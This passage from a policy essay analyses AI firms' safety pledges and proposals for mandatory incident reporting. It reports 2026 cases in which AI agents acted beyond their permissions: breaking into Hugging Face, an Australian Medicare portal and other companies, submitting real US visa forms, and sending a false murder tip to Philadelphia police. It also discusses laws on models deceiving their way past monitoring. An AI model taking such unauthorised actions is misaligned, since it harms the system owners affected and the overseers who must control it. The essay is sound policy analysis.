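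Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. BP's directors could likewise drop their target for cutting oil production because they had made the promise on their own authority. But Anthropic benefited from the impression that its pledge was firm and did little to correct it. The pledge lasted 29 months and never made Anthropic pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done under real pressure.

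### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's exception

In 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The company kept a more general promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

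OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 kept the company's safeguards but added an exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to announce any such change, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more careful than the other developer.

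These conditions are better than weakening a commitment without saying so, but they allow standards to fall in steps. Suppose a careless developer takes precautions worth 2 on some scale, and two others each promise 10 unless a competitor does less. Either could drop to 3 and still be more careful than the first. The exception is therefore most likely to matter when a competitor is careless, which is also when a promise is most needed.

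### Testing a promise to be candid

Anthropic's new policy relies on its risk reports, which the company promised would be "direct, candid, and informative". One test of that promise was how the August 2026 report covered the extent to which AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors could make dangerous advances faster than outsiders can assess them.

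Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross the threshold for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal ninefold yearly gain from more computing power and better algorithms would become an 81-fold gain.

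In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but said the pace had not yet doubled. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was a factor of just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

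METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public report had therefore understated how close Anthropic was to it. The report's statement was consistent with the company's central estimate of 1.97, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. But because Anthropic had chosen 2 as its threshold, readers needed to know that the company thought it might have passed it.

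METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

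Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

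Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it matches Verrecchia's theory, in which companies withhold information because publishing it is costly. Withholding the details might also be right on safety grounds, if publishing them would speed up a race. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. A government could demand the evidence without publishing it, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena it.

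The terms of outside review can also change from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another section of the same report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. Still, a company with a veto can prevent an unfavourable review from becoming public.

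The August report disclosed more on other subjects. Anthropic revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious thing in the report. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming facts when it did not have to. He added the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

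### Which promises held

The promises that held were mostly the cheaper ones.

| Promise | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signers: publish a safety framework | Many did, some did not | Staff time |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | In place since May 2025, with a gap for some contractors | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic: publish regular risk reports | Reports in February and August 2026 | Staff time and some embarrassment |
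| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped before it required a pause | Possibly its position in the industry |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Dropped after nearly seven years | Military contracts |

This list is short, the promises on it were chosen partly because they attracted attention, and the estimates of their costs are rough. The safeguards against biological weapons were not free, either. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require frameworks of this kind. The early promises may therefore have led to rules that outlast them, though this also means that the companies' own policies were the starting point for their regulation.

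The difficulty of keeping a commitment does not fully explain whether a company keeps it. In 2026, Anthropic stood by its limits on the military's use of its models in a confrontation with the US Department of War, despite the risk to the company. Mowshowitz sees more hope in stands that companies take at the time than in promises to take them later. The two are hard to compare, because a company can choose a stand that suits its current interests but may have to keep a promise after those interests have changed.

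### The Paris Call

The newest commitment, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, deals directly with incidents. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

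The developers made some fairly definite commitments to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They accepted outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A shutdown mechanism places little burden on a company until the company has to use it, and the signers did not agree on when they would have to.

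The language on incidents is weaker. The signers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts essential. But on the details they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The information could pass between companies, between governments or between the two, and no particular company or government has to send or receive it.

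The text has one advantage over many reporting laws. It covers "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents, so it could include near misses. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks. These channels could matter more than the companies' own promises, because an employee may report an incident that the company would rather not disclose.

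*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the Call lacks enforcement power. The Call sets no deadline for alerts, does not define a serious incident and has no penalty for failing to report one. A signer could wait a year to report a serious incident and still argue that it had kept its commitment. Under the American order on automated cars, by contrast, a company has five days to report a fatal crash and can face a daily fine if it does not.

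## AI incidents in 2026 and the laws on reporting them

No American federal law sets a reporting deadline like the carmakers' for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour exposes private data, matters to investors or triggers another existing rule. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into or misused other people's computer systems, and the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

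### Four incidents

| Incident | What it affected | When it happened | When the developer found it | Who learned of it from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | An AI company's systems | July | July | The public in July; also the EU's AI Office |
| Medicare breach (OpenAI) | An Australian government statistics portal | June | About August | The Australian government in September |
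| Visa forms (Anthropic) | A US State Department website | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | The department on 8 October, the public on 9 October |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | A Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Late September | The police on 7 October, the public on 9 October |

After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, OpenAI published a technical report, notified the AI Office and let outsiders investigate, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). It handled the Medicare breach worse, waiting about a month after finding it and then emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

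Anthropic's two incidents did little damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official as saying that the department had processed none of the 20 applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026). But the police did not learn of the tip until 81 days after Anthropic's model sent it, and *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the authorities' anger at the delay.

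A reporting deadline would have removed only a small part of that delay. Anthropic has said that it found the tip in late September, but has not given the date. If it was 25 September, the tip had gone unnoticed for 69 days, and Anthropic took another 12 to report it. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 72. If Anthropic had also checked its records every week, the police would have known within about 10 days. For the Medicare breach, however, the same deadline would have eliminated nearly all of the month that OpenAI waited.

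These are only the incidents that became public. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google acknowledged this nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Outside researchers have identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents.

### What the laws require

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power they have used to train a model. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of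 event count as critical safety incidents:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

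LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. New York, like California, exempts the reports from its public-records law.

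The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents also include cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines, such as two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

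In October 2026, a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not explain in their statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

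NIST and two other federal agencies, the National Security Agency and CISA, then published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats its actions as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

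Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an ordinary definition of a cyberattack, in which a computer system is the target, would be inadequate for control incidents. In these, an AI system causes the trouble, and it can do so without hacking anything. NIST's examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

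### Bills in Congress and pre-emption

Congress has not made any of this a legal duty. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. Senators were still considering legislation in mid-September, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escaped agents.

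A federal law could also pre-empt, or displace, the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. For now, most American reporting rules come from the states.

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but a developer that does so and fails to meet it violates California law. By designating voluntary federal guidance, the state could in principle make it binding on developers that choose to follow it.

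### The four incidents under each rule

The table applies each rule to the four incidents. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so its row shows what would happen if the same events took place in 2027.

| Must the developer report it? | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Probably not | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
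| EU AI Act | Unclear, but OpenAI did | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| White House statement (no stated penalty) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the part of the definition on deception might apply. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but a developer could argue that this happened during a test, or that the breach did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

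In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because it arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The code of practice covers the breach more clearly, if it was "serious". It is also unclear whether European rules apply to the Medicare breach, since the victim was in Australia.

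Hoefer thinks the submission of the visa forms looks a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance, since the model was supposed to work on a practice form and submitted real ones. The police tip is harder to classify. According to Anthropic, the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One could argue that nobody told it to submit a murder tip, or that Anthropic had told it to do almost anything it found on the page. In either case, reporting under the guidance is voluntary.

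The binding American rules therefore do not clearly cover any of the four incidents, and the rules that do cover them are voluntary or have no stated penalty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks. The law relies on companies to manage those risks and disclose what they find, and gives government ways to check. A threshold that excludes the best-known AI incident of the law's first year is too high for that purpose. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

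### Which events should trigger a report

Under the current thresholds, whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on luck. Suppose two AI agents escape in the same way. One gets into a database of public statistics, and the other disrupts a hospital's records, so that a patient receives the wrong drug and falls ill. California would require a report only of the second escape, although engineers could learn the same lesson from the first. The near miss that preceded the TWA crash of 1974 went unshared for much the same reason.

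GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. It would:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to tell whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must keep
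6. try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. require developers to plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

There is a strong case for including tests, because three of the four incidents happened during tests, as did Gemini's three break-ins. An agent that reaches the internet during a test can affect the same people as one on sale to the public, whereas a carmaker can crash a prototype on its own track without endangering anyone else. SB 53 already requires incident reports to state whether internal use of a model was involved, so California would mainly have to lower its reporting threshold.

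It is also unclear who should report incidents that occur in tests, because the developer may not run the test, as in the Gemini case. SB 53 places the duty on the developer, and LawAI points out that the law does not protect companies that evaluate models from retaliation for reporting. An outside laboratory that depends on developers for work would take a risk by reporting to the authorities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a matter that still needs work.

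Near misses are harder to define. "A reasonably foreseeable risk" of an incident could describe a large share of what an AI agent does when it has tools and little supervision. If a law required companies to report every such event, they would either overwhelm the regulator with reports or decide which events mattered. Hospital staff who had to decide which events to report left much harm unrecorded.

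Aviation has a voluntary reporting channel alongside the compulsory one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries, also discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. An AI law could require reports of a few concrete events whether or not they caused harm, such as an agent entering a system its developer had no permission to use. Like an air bag going off, that trigger leaves little to the company's judgement, and it would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. A voluntary channel could take other reports, including many near misses, though companies would probably use it less freely than pilots use theirs.

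### A duty to look

Anthropic's searches for incidents show that what a company can disclose depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July 2026 it disclosed three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, after searching about 141,000 records of their activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a batch of records. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and the batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

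Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated check selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for review by Anthropic's model Claude, and the review found no further incident as severe as the four. The visa forms and the police tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light later in September.

The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that had searched for such incidents. SB 53's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't search can avoid the deadline. Polinsky and Shavell warned that such a rule can discourage searching. The American order on car crashes has the same gap, as Ford's case showed.

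A duty to look for incidents would have to specify a minimum, which might include the activities a developer must monitor and how soon after a test it must check the records. GovAI's recommendation on keeping data would support this, because nobody can search deleted records. Regulators would probably know less than developers about where to look, as they did with bicycle brakes and mattresses, so the minimum should be open to revision.

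Developers that search harder for incidents will also look more dangerous, as carmakers with good data links do in NHTSA's figures. One remedy would be to require each developer to state how many records it checked, and how, alongside the number of incidents it found.

Victims can provide a check that does not depend on developers. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files all along but could not have known that an AI model had sent it. If agents carried a reliable mark showing whose they were, as GovAI recommends, a website's owner could report an intrusion without waiting for the developer to find it. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, though it requires the state to review only developers' reports.

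### Who should receive reports, and who should read them

NIST's guidance treats telling the affected parties, telling the government and telling the public as separate practices. The victim usually needs to know first, because a company whose systems an agent has entered can fix the security flaw or check what the agent took. SB 53 requires the developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services or, when lives are at risk, another suitable authority, but not the affected company. OpenAI's email to a general inbox in Australia suggests that governments also need to name a contact before an incident happens.

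Pilots report near misses to NASA because it cannot punish them. By contrast, one of the leaders of the White House task force is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Merken and Scarcella explain that the commission could pursue a company that concealed dangers in its AI systems. An executive who reports an embarrassing failure to the task force is therefore also reporting it to the head of an agency that could take action against the company. That may be acceptable for serious incidents, which a law can compel companies to report, but it is a poor way to collect near misses. NIST would be a more natural recipient for those because it does not regulate AI companies.

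California keeps incident reports from the public. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though even legislators may receive versions with companies' trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined figures. That report will contain nothing from developers if no incident meets the threshold. Even if several do, the figures will not help a customer choose between developers, just as the Voluntary Principles' summaries, which do not name companies, do not help anyone judge a mining company.

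How much to publish depends on what the law is for. Other developers can learn from a failure without knowing whose it was, as airlines do from NASA's reports. But the mine-safety and restaurant studies suggest that companies respond when investors and customers can see their individual results. A reasonable compromise would be to send the full report to the government at once and publish the developer's name, the date and the harm later, once the victim has had time to repair its systems. A requirement to publish such plain facts would also be easier to defend in an American court.

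### Protection for those who report

A useful report explains what went wrong, when engineers learned of it and which safeguards failed. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find the same details just as useful. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. How much protection companies need is unclear. Under the main American law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta think companies are mostly not responsible when their agents act on their own. But that could change as courts hear such cases, and a victim might also sue for negligence.

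The protection should not be so wide that a company can report an incident to avoid paying for it. If the law kept only the report out of evidence, as the laws on aircraft accidents and cyberattacks do, victims could still prove their case from the company's logs. A time limit like the one on pilots' immunity would also help. Protection that covered only reports made within a few days of discovering an incident would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Australia in August.

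IAPS also suggests making a voluntary scheme more binding by having developers pay a deposit before joining. They would get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith, and a developer that left when reporting became embarrassing would lose the rest. This addresses the weakness that ended the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members could leave without a financial penalty. It would not help with developers that refused to join.

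### Independent investigation and penalties

The Hugging Face investigation was voluntary. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Neither California nor the EU requires an outside investigation, and the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. The large American developers have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

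Outside investigators can help even before they reach a conclusion. Anthropic noticed its missing records while preparing to hand material to METR. But a company that invites investigators can limit what they see and publish, while an investigator with legal powers, like the NTSB, does not have to accept such limits. A permanent body of this kind would be expensive, and few people have the necessary skills, so it would have to choose its cases, as the NTSB does with automated cars.

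Investigations should also lead to fixes, but in hospitals they seldom did. GovAI wants developers to write a plan for fixing each failure and regulators to check that they carry it out.

Penalties vary widely. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

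A large maximum penalty is not enough if nobody imposes it, as the UK Modern Slavery Act shows. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI is therefore an important test of whether the EU will enforce its rules. The Cruise case suggests that companies fear losing a permit more than being fined. AI developers generally need no permit to train or release a model, so a reporting law for them has to rely more on fines or on terms in government contracts.

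### The case against a mandate

Companies disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents, although the law did not clearly require them to. OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face although California did not require one. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and announced what it found, including incidents so minor that the victims had not noticed them. A legislator might reasonably fear that a mandate would make companies less forthcoming. If every discovery created a legal duty and a possible fine, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to search less and report only what the law requires.

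That danger is the best reason to pair a duty to report with a duty to look for incidents and some legal protection. But the voluntary record is less impressive than it first appears. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia, and Google acknowledged Gemini's break-ins only when a newspaper asked. GovAI notes that the public also learned of incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. The number of incidents that developers have found but not disclosed is unknown.

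The companies also disclosed these incidents when openness earned them some credit. The Paris Call of November 2026 sets no deadline for alerts and would not oblige its signers to keep disclosing if that credit disappeared. American companies published much less about diversity once the subject became dangerous for them. A mandate can also make a difference when most companies already report voluntarily, as Britain's carbon rule appears to have done.

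A second worry is that reports could help attackers. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This risk is a good argument against immediate publication but a weaker one against confidential reports, though a government database of unrepaired weaknesses would be worth stealing. The database should hold only the technical detail officials need, and officials should delay publication until the victims have made repairs.

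Reporting an incident could also expose a company to lawsuits. A safe harbour can reduce this risk but not the damage to the company's reputation. But investors may also punish companies for concealing incidents, as they may have done with companies that hid cyberattacks.

Critics are right that definitions age quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. California passed its law that September, and within a year officials were explaining why it did not cover AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. A legislature that had waited until 2026 might have written a better definition.

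Waiting also deprives legislators of the evidence that each year of reports would give them for writing the definition. An agency that can amend its own rules, as NHTSA has done, could revise the definition later, but it could also loosen the rules. Legislators could limit this risk by writing a few basic reporting triggers into the statute, such as deaths and unauthorised entry into other people's systems, and letting the agency add more.

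The definition of a frontier developer may become outdated even sooner than that of an incident. California encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on open models, which anyone can download and run, in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who demonstrated in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next. The developer may not be watching when someone runs a model at home, so requiring developers to report incidents would do little here. Reports from victims and security firms would be more useful.

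The remaining objection is that large companies may welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals. OpenAI's request for a stronger law in California is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that OpenAI had decided the law was too weak. The size of the burden depends on what the law requires. Filing a report of a serious AI incident need not take many times longer than filing a crash report, which takes about two hours. Searching the records of millions of agent runs takes far more work, and a small developer would have fewer staff to do it.

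A law could therefore require every frontier developer to report the incidents it knows about, and scale the duty to search for others to the number of agents each developer runs. A small developer with few agents would have few records to check. Exempting small developers would protect competition better, but a breach does the same damage to a system's owner whatever the size of the company whose agent broke in.
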